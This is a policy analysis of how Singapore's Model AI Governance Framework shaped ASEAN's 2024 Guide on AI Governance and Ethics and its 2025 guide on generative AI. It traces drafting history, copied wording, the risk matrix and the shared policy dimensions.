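# Singapore's influence on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

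## How Singapore came to lead the drafting of ASEAN's AI guide

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the 2024 Guide) is a voluntary handbook on how to build and use artificial intelligence responsibly. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Southeast Asia's main regional organisation, launched it in Singapore on 2 February 2024. It covers traditional AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, such as software that screens job applications. In January 2025 ASEAN added a second guide, on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Singapore led the drafting of the first guide and chairs the working group that wrote the second. Both times, it already had its own national framework to draw on.

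Neither guide is binding, but ASEAN encourages governments in the region to consult the 2024 Guide when they make their own AI policies. This gives Singapore, with about six million people, a chance to influence rules in a region of more than 650 million.

### Why ASEAN issues guidance

ASEAN had ten members when it issued the guides: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Timor-Leste attended the launch meeting as an observer, according to *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024), a press release from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). It became the eleventh member in October 2025. Under the ASEAN Charter of 2007, members decide by consultation and consensus. They do not take majority votes in ordinary business, so one determined government can hold up a text.

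ASEAN also has no parliament and no power to make laws. Six months before the launch, Kristina Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, predicted in *ASEAN's New Dilemma* (2023) that any regional AI policy would consist of best practices, because ASEAN had no counterpart to the European Parliament that could pass anything stronger. She also noted that four of the ten members, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, had no national AI strategy, and that in 2020 Singapore had about 128,000 secure internet servers per million people while Myanmar had 14. It is hard to imagine one set of compliance duties that would make sense in both places. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council, a lobby for American companies in the region, gave much the same reason for the guide's light touch.

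A voluntary AI guide therefore followed existing ASEAN practice. ASEAN already offered companies model contract clauses for sending personal data across borders, which they can use to meet the data protection law of every member state. It had also adopted eleven non-binding United Nations norms on how states should behave in cyberspace and developed guidelines for applying them. Josephine Teo, then Singapore's minister for communications and information, cited both as models of practical cooperation when she opened the launch meeting (Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*).

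The need for consensus probably also helped Singapore. Ten governments with unequal expertise will struggle to write a technical document from scratch, so a member that arrives with a finished and tested text, as Singapore did, has a head start.

### The Model Framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, also serves as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). In that role it published the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework). It released the first edition on 23 January 2019 and the second on 21 January 2020, both at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. Launching domestic guidance there suggests that Singapore wanted foreign readers from the start. S Iswaran, Teo's predecessor as minister, wrote of a "unique contribution to the global discourse on AI ethics" in his foreword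 to the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020).

Iswaran described that contribution as turning ethical principles into things a company can do. The PDPC observed that many bodies had already tried to write a code of ethics, and that a common core was emerging, with some variation between cultures, jurisdictions and industries. So instead of trying to write a new code, it collected the existing principles in an annex and concentrated on converting them "into implementable practices". For instance, a company that cares about safety can enter it as a risk in its existing risk management system, where managers will have to deal with it.

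The PDPC built the framework on two principles. Companies that use AI in decision-making should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric, with people's well-being and safety as the first consideration. The practical advice then falls into four areas:

- internal governance, or who in the company answers for AI and how;
- the level of human involvement in decisions that AI makes or supports;
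- operations management, which includes the handling of data and the selection and upkeep of models;
- communication with customers, staff and other stakeholders.

How much of this a company should do depends on how complex its AI is, how much it relies on AI for decisions, and how severe and likely the effects on individuals are. The PDPC gives the example that an autonomous decision in medical diagnosis matters more than one in a product recommendation. The framework is meant for organisations that deploy AI "at scale", so a firm whose updated office software happens to include an AI feature can ignore it.

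The second edition was largely meant to make the first more usable. The PDPC added industry examples to every section, explained more fully what a human supervisor of an AI system does, and included robustness, reproducibility and auditability as further measures. The edition was published with a self-assessment guide, which IMDA and the PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum, and a separate collection of company case studies.

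The PDPC's framework was also easy to adapt for other countries, partly because of what it left out. It did not address legal liability, intellectual property or the effects of AI on employment. Its advice was not specific to any industry, technology or size of company, and it warned that following the framework would not exempt anyone from existing law. Because it imposed no legal duties and took no position on liability, it could be adapted to ten legal systems with little change. A critic of soft regulation would call these omissions the weakness of the approach, but they were convenient for ASEAN, which needs every member's agreement.

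Singapore also had more practice than its neighbours in this kind of diplomacy. Of the six national AI strategies Fong compared, only Singapore's and Malaysia's included plans to work through international bodies. Singapore was further along and had places in the AI expert groups of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission.

### From the masterplan to a draft

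The 2024 Guide formally originated in ASEAN's Digital Masterplan 2025, a five-year plan adopted in 2021 with more than 37 "enabling actions". Enabling Action 2.7 was to adopt a regional policy on best practice for "AI governance and ethics, IoT spectrum and technology". The Masterplan explained the part on IoT (the Internet of Things, meaning networked sensors and devices) at greater length, using the example of an airport choosing between wireless standards (ASEAN, 2021). It gave AI two sentences, the second of which suggested that a regional guide "could be developed to promote understanding and trust". ASEAN listed the action under broadband infrastructure and rated it of medium importance.

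ASEAN set a timetable only for the actions it rated as high importance. The ASEAN Secretariat and the "commissioning" member states could schedule the others, including Enabling Action 2.7, as they saw fit. An interested government could therefore take up that action when it chose.

ASEAN's digital ministers held their annual meeting on the Philippine island of Boracay on 9 and 10 February 2023. They noted that a study of the region's AI landscape was complete and welcomed the development of a guide during 2023, according to the joint statement in MDDI's *The 3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting and Related Meetings at the Philippines* (2023). Inquirer's *3rd ADGMIN presses for Asean inclusive, human-centric, sustainable digital future* (2023) reports that Ivan John Uy, the Philippine minister who chaired the meeting, listed AI governance and ethics among the projects of the 2022 work cycle.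 Singapore was vice-chair and was due to host the next meeting.

Later in 2023, MDDI wrote in a parliamentary reply, *Feasibility of Establishing Body to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that Singapore, as the upcoming chair, hoped to develop the guide with the other members. Then in June, Reuters published the first inside account of the talks, *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023). Five officials confirmed that the guide was being drafted, and three sources said Singapore was leading the work. They would not describe the contents because the talks were at an early stage and the ASEAN process is confidential.

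### European lobbying and the October draft

Meanwhile, the European Union (EU) wanted other countries to follow its approach to AI regulation. It was still negotiating its AI Act, a binding law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its officials hoped the act would become a world standard, as its data protection law had. Reuters' *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries* (July 2023) reports that officials from the EU and its member states held talks with at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. The rules they promoted would have made technology companies disclose AI-generated content and the copyrighted material they use. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, said the aim was to see EU regulation "copied, applicable and mirrored" abroad.

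Seven people close to the talks described the response as lukewarm. A Singaporean official said the country preferred to watch how the technology developed before adapting its rules. Officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might stifle innovation. The Philippine remark is one of the few signs of what another ASEAN member thought during the drafting, and it suggests that Singapore did not have to talk its neighbours out of a European-style law.

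Reuters obtained a confidential draft of the guide and reported on it on 11 October 2023 in *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023). Three sources said that the draft was circulating among technology companies for feedback and that Meta, IBM and Google had received it. Meta and Google did not respond to Reuters. Stephen Braim, IBM's vice president of government affairs in Asia, told Reuters he was pleased that the guide "aligns closely with other leading AI frameworks". He named the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but did not mention Singapore's framework. Unnamed technology executives said that the hands-off approach limited the compliance burden in a region where local laws were already complex.

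Unlike the European proposal, the draft did not list unacceptable uses of AI. It advised companies to set up a structure for assessing AI risks and to train staff in AI governance, but left the specifics to companies and local regulators. It also asked companies to take account of cultural differences between countries. The draft warned about misinformation and deepfakes but, understandably, left each government to work out its own response, since rules on censorship and hate speech differ widely in the region. Thailand, for example, has laws against criticising its monarchy. After the launch, analysts told the German broadcaster DW that ASEAN's members find it difficult to agree on how to handle harmful AI-generated content.

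Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood AI's harms and benefits. Reuters did not name the countries, so Singapore may be one of them. European officials sounded less ambitious than in July. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU wanted similar principles and was "not seeking full harmonisation", and van Huffelen spoke of coming together on the basic principles of human rights.

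Reuters called ASEAN's approach business-friendly in a report that presented it as a setback for Europe. ASEAN apparently did not take the term as a criticism, since it later described its own guide as "business-friendly" in a July 2024 bulletin for companies (ASEAN, 2024).

### The launch, and who takes the credit

The text was probably settled by the end of 2023. The file that ASEAN posted online (cited in Fong 2024, *From Paper to Practice*) has 201223 in its name, apparently for 20 December 2023. Teo chaired the ministers' meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. The ministers endorsed the guide and welcomed a recommendation to set up a Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore now chairs.

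In their joint statement (ASEAN, 2024), the ministers called the guide a "practical and implementable tool" to support the trusted deployment of AI. The previous June, a spokesman for Singapore's communications ministry had told Reuters that it would be a "practical and implementable step" to support the trusted deployment of AI. The similar wording shows that the ministers were using Singapore's language. It is weaker evidence of Singapore's influence on the guide itself, since the host of a meeting usually has a lot of influence over the closing statement.

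IMDA describes the guide as "Led by Singapore" on its web page *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, last updated in September 2025, and says that IMDA led the guide's development. It also describes "extensive consultations" with the member states, industry and ASEAN's dialogue and development partners, a group of outside powers and organisations that includes China, Japan, the United States and the EU. IMDA is describing its own work, but the three sources who spoke to Reuters in June 2023 had also said that Singapore was leading. Teo spoke more modestly at the launch, saying that Singapore had "collaborated with fellow Member States" and thanking each of them for its contributions.

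It is much harder to establish what those contributions were. Fong also describes a collaborative process, with views from all ten members, but she does not report what any of them asked for. The accounts from ASEAN, IMDA and Reuters contain no earlier draft and, apart from remarks by a few officials, no statement of another member government's position. They also don't show what Meta, IBM and Google wrote back, or whether the drafters changed anything as a result. If a government objected to a passage in 2023 and got it removed, these accounts would not show it.

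ASEAN's account of its sources does not clarify Singapore's part either. In the introduction to the 2024 Guide, ASEAN names two documents that the drafters consulted: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the EU's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The EU guidelines are voluntary and predate the AI Act. The Model Framework appears a few lines earlier, next to an OECD recommendation, as an example of the principles that governments and international bodies had begun to issue. ASEAN does not describe it as a source. The evidence that it was the main source is in the wording of the Framework and the Guide.

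## The 2024 guide compared with Singapore's Model Framework

Section C of the 2024 Guide advises companies under four headings: "Internal governance structures and measures", "Determining the level of human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making", "Operations management" and "Stakeholder interaction and communication". The Model Framework has the same four headings in the same order. Two of them show that the drafters used its second edition, from January 2020. The PDPC's first edition, from 2019, called the part on human oversight "Determining AI Decision-Making Model" and the part on communication "Customer Relationship Management".

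The ASEAN Guide copies its one-sentence descriptions of all four headings from the PDPC's Model Framework, adding only two commas. It keeps a grammatical error in the description of the part on human involvement, "a methodology to aid organisations in setting its risk appetite for use of AI", where "its" should be "their".

The law firm Linklaters briefly compared the two texts in *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* and found that they had the same core components and similar substance. It did not discuss the wording, where the link is easiest to see.

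### Shared wording on human oversight

The 2024 guide copies most heavily from the Model Framework in its section on human oversight. It repeats paragraphs 3.9 to 3.17 in almost the same order, with some sentences unchanged and others lightly reworded.

| Subject | PDPC, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a company should begin | "Having clarity on the objective of using AI is a key first step" | Identical |
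| Whose values matter | "societal norms or expectations of the territories in which the organisations operate" | "societal norms or expectations of the operating region" |
| What counts as harm | "will depend on the context and vary from sector to sector" | "will depend on the context, varying from sector to sector" |
| Human approval of every decision | "impractical in the case of driverless vehicles" | Identical |
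| Systems that act alone | "full control without the option of human override" | Identical |

The ASEAN Guide's remark about driverless vehicles comes from footnote 4 of the Model Framework, but appears in the guide's main text. The ASEAN Guide also reuses examples from the Model Framework. Both warn that markets could become more volatile if many investors follow the same automated stock recommendations. Both also suggest explaining a refusal to a customer with the sentence "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", and they are unlikely to have arrived at the 15% figure independently.

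The guide's advice on cultural differences, which Reuters noticed in the October 2023 draft, expands on a point the PDPC had already made. The PDPC advised companies working in several countries to consider differences in social norms, since gaming advertisements, for example, may be acceptable in one country and not in another. ASEAN added that its members differ in digital maturity.

### The probability-severity matrix

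Both documents use the same two-by-two grid to help a company decide how closely people should supervise an AI system. The company asks how likely the system is to cause harm and how serious that harm would be. Each answer is either high or low, which gives four boxes. It then chooses one of three levels of human involvement:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** the AI only makes recommendations, and a person takes every decision.
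- **Human-over-the-loop:** the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and can take over. The PDPC's example is a satellite navigation system whose route the driver can change. ASEAN's is a self-driving car whose driver keeps both hands on the wheel.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the AI acts by itself and nobody can override it.

Neither document has numerical thresholds, so the company has to judge what "high" means. It can also consider whether the harm is physical or reversible, and whether human involvement is feasible. The PDPC illustrates this last factor with Grab, a Singapore-based ride-hailing company that matches drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. No human could review each match, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone, so Grab leaves people out of the loop.

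Both documents use product recommendations to illustrate the human-out-of-the-loop approach. In the PDPC's example, an online retailer wants to automate its food recommendations using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The harm is that customers see products they don't want. Its severity is low because they still decide what to buy, and its probability depends on how well the system works. The PDPC concludes that the retailer needs no human in the loop whether the probability is high or low, but that the retailer should review this choice regularly. The ASEAN guide does not work through the grid of severity and probability for its own example.

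In both documents, the AI may suggest what is wrong with a patient, but a doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, since a wrong diagnosis can be very serious even if it is rare. The PDPC adds that the doctor needs enough information to judge the suggestion, such as which factors the system used and how much weight it gave them.

The ASEAN Guide improves on this example by warning about automation bias. A doctor who has seen the system get it right many times may start approving its output out of habit and miss the occasional mistake. This warning matters because a doctor who approves everything does little to protect patients. The Guide also asks whether the AI's output is the only basis for a decision or one of many.

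ASEAN also added a sorting of AI systems into minimal, medium and high risk, which the PDPC does not use. This addition works less well because the definitions of minimal and high risk fill the whole grid and leave no box for medium risk. Minimal risk means low severity and low probability, which is one box. High risk means high severity "and/or" high probability, which covers the other three. ASEAN says only that medium-risk systems need an appropriate level of human control, depending on the system and the industry.

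Taken literally, these definitions also contradict ASEAN's example. If a shop's recommendations were often wrong, the probability of harm would be high, so its system would be high risk and need close human control. Most companies would presumably ignore this and give severity more weight, as the PDPC did with the food retailer.

### Singaporean tools and case studies

ASEAN also sends its readers to several Singaporean publications and tools. The main ones are:

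- **AI Verify**, a testing toolkit from IMDA. It runs technical tests for explainability, fairness and robustness, and has checklists for other principles such as transparency and security. ASEAN recommends it to companies and also cites it in its advice to governments on which tools to promote.
- **The self-assessment guide** that accompanies the Model Framework. ASEAN recommends it for managing risk, together with a playbook from the US standards institute NIST.
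- **The PDPC's guide to job redesign**, which ASEAN cites twice, on how companies can adapt their employees' work to AI.

The ASEAN Guide mentions other Singaporean material more briefly, including a professional certificate in AI ethics and IMDA's data-sharing framework. It also recommends tools from elsewhere, such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate which inputs most affected a model's output. But it does not recommend any AI governance tool from an ASEAN member other than Singapore.

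Three of the six case studies are also Singaporean. The others come from Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate whose management committee vets all AI-related decisions; Gojek, an Indonesian app company that tests its models on a fixed set of data before deployment; and EY, a global accounting and consulting firm that sorts its models into high, medium and low risk. No case study covers an organisation based in any of the other seven member states.

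The first Singaporean case is UCARE.AI, a start-up whose software predicts patients' hospital bills. According to ASEAN, the company used the software in four Singapore hospitals and "turned to the Model AI Governance Framework" to win users' trust. ASEAN therefore illustrates its own guide with a company that was following Singapore's framework. UCARE.AI had also given feedback on the Model Framework, and the PDPC thanked the company in the 2020 edition.

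The second case is the Smart Nation Group, part of Singapore's government. Its teams can experiment internally without permission, but they need approval before they test a product on outside users and again before they release it. The products use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so the case is an odd choice for a guide to traditional AI. The drafters may simply have used the material Singapore had available.

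The third case comes from Singapore's Ministry of Education, which was developing a system that recommends learning material to each student. Teachers can monitor students' progress, step in when necessary and add their own recommendations.

### The risk assessment template

Annex A of the 2024 Guide is a questionnaire that companies can use to assess an AI system. ASEAN acknowledges that the template is "adapted from" Singapore's self-assessment guide. That guide is the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020).

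Both questionnaires have a section on the company's objectives, followed by one for each of the four headings. ASEAN reduced the number of questions from 64 to 39 and added a column for answers. Many of the questions are almost the same. The World Economic Forum's first question is "Has your organization defined a clear purpose in using the identified AI solution", and ASEAN's is "Has a clear purpose in using the identified AI system been defined".

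The editing left a few traces of the Singaporean original in the ASEAN guide. For example, the guide advises companies to comply with data protection laws "such as PDPA" without specifying the country. In the original, the abbreviation clearly refers to Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act, but Malaysia and Thailand have laws of the same name.

Some of the cuts made the template less useful. The Forum marked its more specialised questions, such as whether an independent team can reproduce the model's results, "Relevant only in limited scenarios". ASEAN kept that question but dropped the label, and advises companies only in general terms to consider what is relevant to them, so a small firm could easily spend time on checks it doesn't need. ASEAN also left out the question whether users can request a review of important decisions that affected them, although it recommends such reviews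 in section C.

### What ASEAN added

The PDPC based the Model Framework on two broad principles. ASEAN has seven:

1. Transparency and explainability: companies tell people when they use AI and how it reaches its decisions.
2. Fairness and equity: they test their systems regularly for bias and correct it.
3. Security and safety: they assess the risks before deployment and protect their systems against attack.
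4. Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and not trick them into bad decisions.
5. Privacy and data governance: companies obey data protection law and collect no data they don't need.
6. Accountability and integrity: they answer for what their systems decide.
7. Robustness and reliability: a system should cope with unexpected input and give consistent results.

ASEAN's list is longer partly because it includes topics that the PDPC covers elsewhere. The PDPC treats robustness and data protection as practical measures, and includes accountability and security in its annex of existing ethical principles. The annex also lists "human rights alignment", which ASEAN did not adopt as a principle. ASEAN gives no reason, but ten governments with very different political systems would probably have found it hard to agree on that principle.

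Some of the additions cover subjects that the PDPC had deliberately left out. The PDPC had excluded catastrophic failures caused by cyberattacks, whereas ASEAN asks companies to guard against threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. The PDPC had also excluded AI's effects on employment, which ASEAN asks companies to assess before deploying AI on a large scale. For practical help, ASEAN refers companies to the PDPC's job-redesign guide. Energy use is another new subject.

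ASEAN took other material from outside the region. Its definition of AI closely follows NIST's and replaces the PDPC's description of technologies that simulate human traits. This fits with IBM's Stephen Braim comparing the draft to NIST's work when he saw it. ASEAN also cites NIST in its list of six kinds of bias, whereas the PDPC had concentrated on two. The guide's diagram of how a company can pass difficult ethical questions up to senior staff comes from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators.

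The PDPC's Model Framework describes three stages of operations management: preparing data, training models and using the chosen model. The ASEAN guide has five, from defining the problem to monitoring after deployment. It lists questions for each stage, such as whether AI will "actually improve the problem, or cause new ones". Linklaters singled out these questions as a feature of the ASEAN guide and suggested that companies consult both documents.

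The largest addition is the advice to governments, since the PDPC wrote only for organisations. ASEAN recommends that its member states train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote governance tools and educate the public. For the region, it proposes a working group, guidance on generative AI and a collection of case studies. The collection also follows Singapore's example, since the PDPC published its own case studies with the 2020 framework. ASEAN does not recommend that any government pass an AI law or set up a regulator.

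### Could the likeness come from shared sources?

The two documents might resemble each other because both draw on the same international work. Iswaran wrote in his foreword to the PDPC's second edition that the edition included feedback from the European Commission and OECD expert groups. Fong describes the UNESCO recommendation and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines as the foundation for ASEAN's seven principles. The EU guidelines also have seven headings, and one of them, "privacy and data governance", is identical to one of ASEAN's.

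Similar wording in the principles is weak evidence of Singaporean influence. For instance, the PDPC and ASEAN both warn against algorithmic decisions with "discriminatory or unjust impacts" on different demographic groups. But the PDPC took its list of principles from several international sources, so the phrase may well be older than either document.

Shared sources are a much less convincing explanation for section C. UNESCO adopted its recommendation in November 2021, almost two years after the second edition of the Model Framework, so the PDPC cannot have copied from it. The EU guidelines appeared in April 2019, between the two editions, and could have influenced the second, but the first already had the four-part structure. The EU guidelines call supervisory control "human-on-the-loop". The PDPC mentions that term as an alternative to its preferred "human-over-the-loop", which is the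 only one ASEAN uses.

The headings from 2020, the grammatical slip and the 15% example are even harder to explain without direct copying. Some sentences in section C may still have an older source. ASEAN most likely took its principles largely from international documents and much of its practical advice from Singapore. Singapore had drawn on international work too, which probably made its text seem less foreign to the other members.

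### The voluntary and business-friendly clauses

ASEAN states in both the introduction and the conclusion of its guide that use is voluntary. The Model Framework is also voluntary. However, the PDPC referred only to "current laws and regulations", whereas ASEAN says that its guide does not replace "any existing or upcoming laws". Several governments in the region might still legislate, and the word "upcoming" means that a member could endorse the guide without limiting what it did later.

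Companies also assess their own risks. They define harm, place their systems on the grid and choose the level of human involvement, and neither document requires anyone outside the company to check the result. Fong points out that this makes organisations responsible for ethical AI and leaves governments in a supporting role. She also warns that compliance tends to cost small firms more per employee than large ones. ASEAN partly recognises this problem, saying that a central body to oversee AI may be too onerous for smaller companies.

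Companies can also decide for themselves whether to let customers opt out of an AI service, after weighing factors such as the risk to individuals and the difficulty of running two systems at once. ASEAN took five of the six factors on the PDPC's list and dropped the cost of alternatives. If a company buys its AI from a developer, ASEAN suggests that the two settle liability between themselves by contract.

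Both documents protect trade secrets. The PDPC warns that explaining an algorithm in detail could expose confidential business information or help criminals evade fraud checks. ASEAN makes the same two points and gives the example of the trading algorithms behind automated investment advice. It also repeats the PDPC's assurance that a company can make its system auditable without publishing its intellectual property. ASEAN slightly narrows the wording, from information about business models to "certain confidential information" about them.

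The ASEAN guide is less specific about audits than Singapore's framework and omits the PDPC's short annex on algorithm audits. In these audits, experts examine how a system works, usually at a regulator's request. The annex notes that audits can be expensive and advises companies to protect their secrets with non-disclosure agreements, but it allows for a regulator looking inside the system.

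## The 2025 guide on generative AI and Singapore's continuing role

ASEAN wrote the 2024 Guide for traditional AI, but also named six risks of generative AI in it for later work. These became the starting point of the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* (the Expanded Guide), which ASEAN launched on 17 January 2025:

- **Mistakes and anthropomorphism:** a system makes errors in fluent, persuasive language, and people treat it as if it were human.
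- **Inaccurate responses and disinformation:** false information spreads and people lose trust in reliable sources.
- **Deepfakes, impersonation and fraud:** criminals produce realistic fake images, voices or emails.
- **Infringement of intellectual property:** developers train a system on copyrighted works without a legal basis, or its output is too close to an existing work.
- **Privacy and confidentiality:** a system reproduces personal data from its training material, or employees type company secrets into it.
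- **Embedded biases:** a system repeats stereotypes from its training data.

The 2024 Guide cites a Singaporean discussion paper, *Generative AI: Implications for Trust and Governance*. IMDA published it in June 2023 with the AI company Aicadium and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA had just set up to develop AI testing tools. IMDA later mentioned bias, misuse, hallucination, copyright infringement, lack of explainability and value alignment among the paper's concerns. The first four are also among ASEAN's six risks, and explainability was already one of the 2024 Guide's seven principles. Value alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues what people want, is not among the six risks.

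The structure of the Expanded Guide is much better evidence of Singapore's influence than the overlap, which doesn't prove much because most lists of generative AI risks from 2023 look similar.

### The nine policy areas

In early 2024, the US-ASEAN Business Council noted that no ASEAN member had a governance framework for generative AI, but that Singapore was drafting one. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published the final version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) (the Generative AI Framework), on 30 May 2024. It has nine parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. Less than eight months later, ASEAN organised the recommendations in its 2025 guide under the same nine names in the same order, and also called them dimensions.

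| Area | Singapore, 2024 | ASEAN, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility in advance; consider insurance and changes to the law | Develop a common understanding of shared responsibility |
| Data | Clarify how privacy law applies; discuss copyright; build trusted datasets | Share data in regional languages; coordinate data protection |
| Trusted development and deployment | Agree on safety practices, tests and what to disclose | Write regional safety guidelines; agree on what to disclose |
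| Incident reporting | Set up reporting channels; define severe incidents | Agree on what incident reporting involves |
| Testing and assurance | Standardise tests; accredit independent testers | Develop regional benchmarks; agree on preferred tools |
| Security | Build in security from the start; develop new filters and forensic tools | Promote the search for weaknesses; share information; write guidelines |
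| Content provenance (where content comes from) | Help publishers display watermarks; standardise labels for edits | Share good practice; collect real examples |
| Safety and alignment research | Invest more; coordinate research globally | Share research; connect national institutes |
| AI for public good | Widen access; improve public services; retrain workers; save energy | Collect examples of good use; educate the public |

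Some of the wording is also similar. Both documents compare generative AI to other software. IMDA wrote that generative AI "involves multiple layers in the tech stack", and ASEAN wrote that it "involves multiple layers in its technology stack". Both call incident reporting "an established practice".

The recommendations differ more than the headings. IMDA addressed policymakers, companies, researchers and the public. ASEAN addressed only policymakers at the regional level and explicitly left out recommendations to national governments. Its guide lists 14 measures, all under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". Most consist of holding forums, writing guidelines or collecting examples, which is roughly what an organisation without lawmaking powers can do. In the conclusion, however, ASEAN recommends that member states apply the guide voluntarily, so it is not entirely clear who is supposed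 to act.

The ASEAN guide also has a gap on copyright. IMDA set out the dispute between copyright owners, who want payment and licences, and those who argue that training a model does not infringe copyright. It took no side but asked policymakers to bring the parties together. The ASEAN guide lists infringement among its six main risks, but none of its 14 measures mentions copyright.

### Shared responsibility

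Several companies are usually involved in a generative AI product. A bank, for example, might build a chatbot on one company's model and run it on another company's servers. If the chatbot gives a customer harmful advice, it may be hard to say which company should have prevented it.

IMDA proposed that each company be responsible for what it controls. It took the idea from cloud computing, where providers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon set out which security measures they handle and which they leave to their customers. Model developers would lead in dividing the responsibilities because they know their models best. The division would depend on the type of model, since a deployer has more control over a model it can download than over one it can only use through the developer. A deployer that downloads a model should get it from a reputable platform, to reduce the risk of a tampered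 copy.

IMDA also considered how users could get compensation for harm. Some developers, including Adobe, Google and OpenAI, had already agreed to cover certain copyright claims against their customers. IMDA suggested that governments update their laws to deal with less clear-cut cases, and cited EU proposals that would make it easier for users to prove damage. For anything still not covered, it raised the possibility of no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame.

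The 2025 guide adopts Singapore's comparison with cloud computing but leaves out compensation, and it does not mention indemnity, insurance or changes to liability law. Singapore's earlier Model Framework had also avoided liability, but Singapore has since addressed it. The guide suggests forums where developers, deployers, cloud companies, regulators and civil society can discuss their roles. These might produce a voluntary framework, in line with the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed for developers of advanced AI.

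### Disclosure modelled on food labels

A company that buys access to a model often knows little about how the developer made or tested it. IMDA's remedy is a standard disclosure, which it compares to "food or ingredient labels". It suggests seven items:

1. the types of training data and how the developer processed them;
2. the computing infrastructure used for training and, where possible, its environmental impact;
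3. the tests carried out and their main results;
4. the safety measures in place;
5. known risks and limitations;
6. the intended use;
7. how the developer uses and protects users' data.

If every label listed the same items, buyers could compare models. IMDA would let developers limit the detail to protect trade secrets. But it wants developers of high-risk models, such as those with implications for national security, to be more transparent with governments, and it suggests that policymakers set thresholds above which extra oversight applies.

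ASEAN repeats the comparison with food labels almost word for word. It recommends that the region agree on "common disclosure elements" but does not propose a list. IMDA's first item does appear elsewhere in the Expanded Guide, where ASEAN asks organisations to be open about the types of training data they used and how they processed them. ASEAN leaves out the thresholds and the additional disclosure to governments, and it reminds readers four times to protect commercially sensitive information, so a company could follow this advice and still disclose very little.

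Singapore has since developed the idea further at home. In July 2026 it launched voluntary transparency guidelines for chatbots, described in Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). Under the guidelines, providers state in one place what a chatbot can and cannot do, how they keep it safe, what happens to users' data and where to report concerns. Teo compared the card to a medicine label. Google, Meta and several large Singaporean companies said they intended to use the guidelines as a reference over the following year. In June, Goh (2026) had reported in *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps* that the plan also involved engagement with ASEAN. If ASEAN writes its own list of disclosure items, the Singaporean card is an obvious model.

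### Incident reporting

IMDA borrowed its approach to incidents from cybersecurity. Software companies often invite outside researchers to look for weaknesses and report them privately. The company then typically has 90 days to fix the problem before it becomes public. IMDA suggested that AI developers open similar channels for safety problems.

IMDA wants companies to have internal procedures for responding after harm has occurred and, depending on the impact, to notify the public and the government. This requires defining which incidents are severe enough to report. IMDA pointed to the EU AI Act as a reference, summarising its definition of a serious incident and its 15-day deadline for reporting one.

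ASEAN is more cautious than IMDA, which had called incident reporting structures and processes key. It discusses how to decide "whether incident reporting structures and processes are necessary". It points out that companies may already have to report data breaches and cyberattacks, and that governments may need to streamline these duties. This concern is sensible because a leak of personal data from a chatbot could otherwise lead to several overlapping reports. ASEAN's only measure is a common understanding of how to define, track, document and report incidents, based on terms from cybersecurity and the OECD. It does not suggest a deadline or say which authority should receive reports.

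A shared definition would still be useful. Without one, the eleven member governments could each collect reports and be unable to compare them.

### Local languages and use cases

ASEAN's most substantial additions concern language and culture. Developers train most leading models largely on English text, so the models work less well in Thai, Vietnamese or Khmer. IMDA had briefly suggested that governments build datasets for languages with little digital text. ASEAN proposes a shared collection of data in the region's languages, and tests that reflect those languages and the region's values. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Burmese, so these tests matter for safety as well as convenience.

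Two of the four detailed use cases concern language models:

- **PhoGPT**, from the Vietnamese company VinAI, is a small open model trained on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text. Training took three months on relatively few processors.
- **ThaiLLM** is a Thai public project with a budget of about US$3 million. It is meant to give start-ups an open Thai-language model to build on.

The third is Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open toolkit for testing language models, which combines standard question sets with automated attempts to provoke harmful answers. The fourth is the consulting firm Accenture's internal programme for assessing AI risks. This selection is more regionally balanced than that of the 2024 Guide, where half of the case studies came from Singapore, though ASEAN also briefly describes two other Singaporean projects, the SEA-LION language model and a set of guidelines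 on securing AI systems.

ASEAN also suggests agreeing on a list of preferred testing tools for the region. Singapore's Project Moonshot is the only toolkit it describes in that chapter, so Singapore would have an advantage if ASEAN drew up the list.

### Frontier risks

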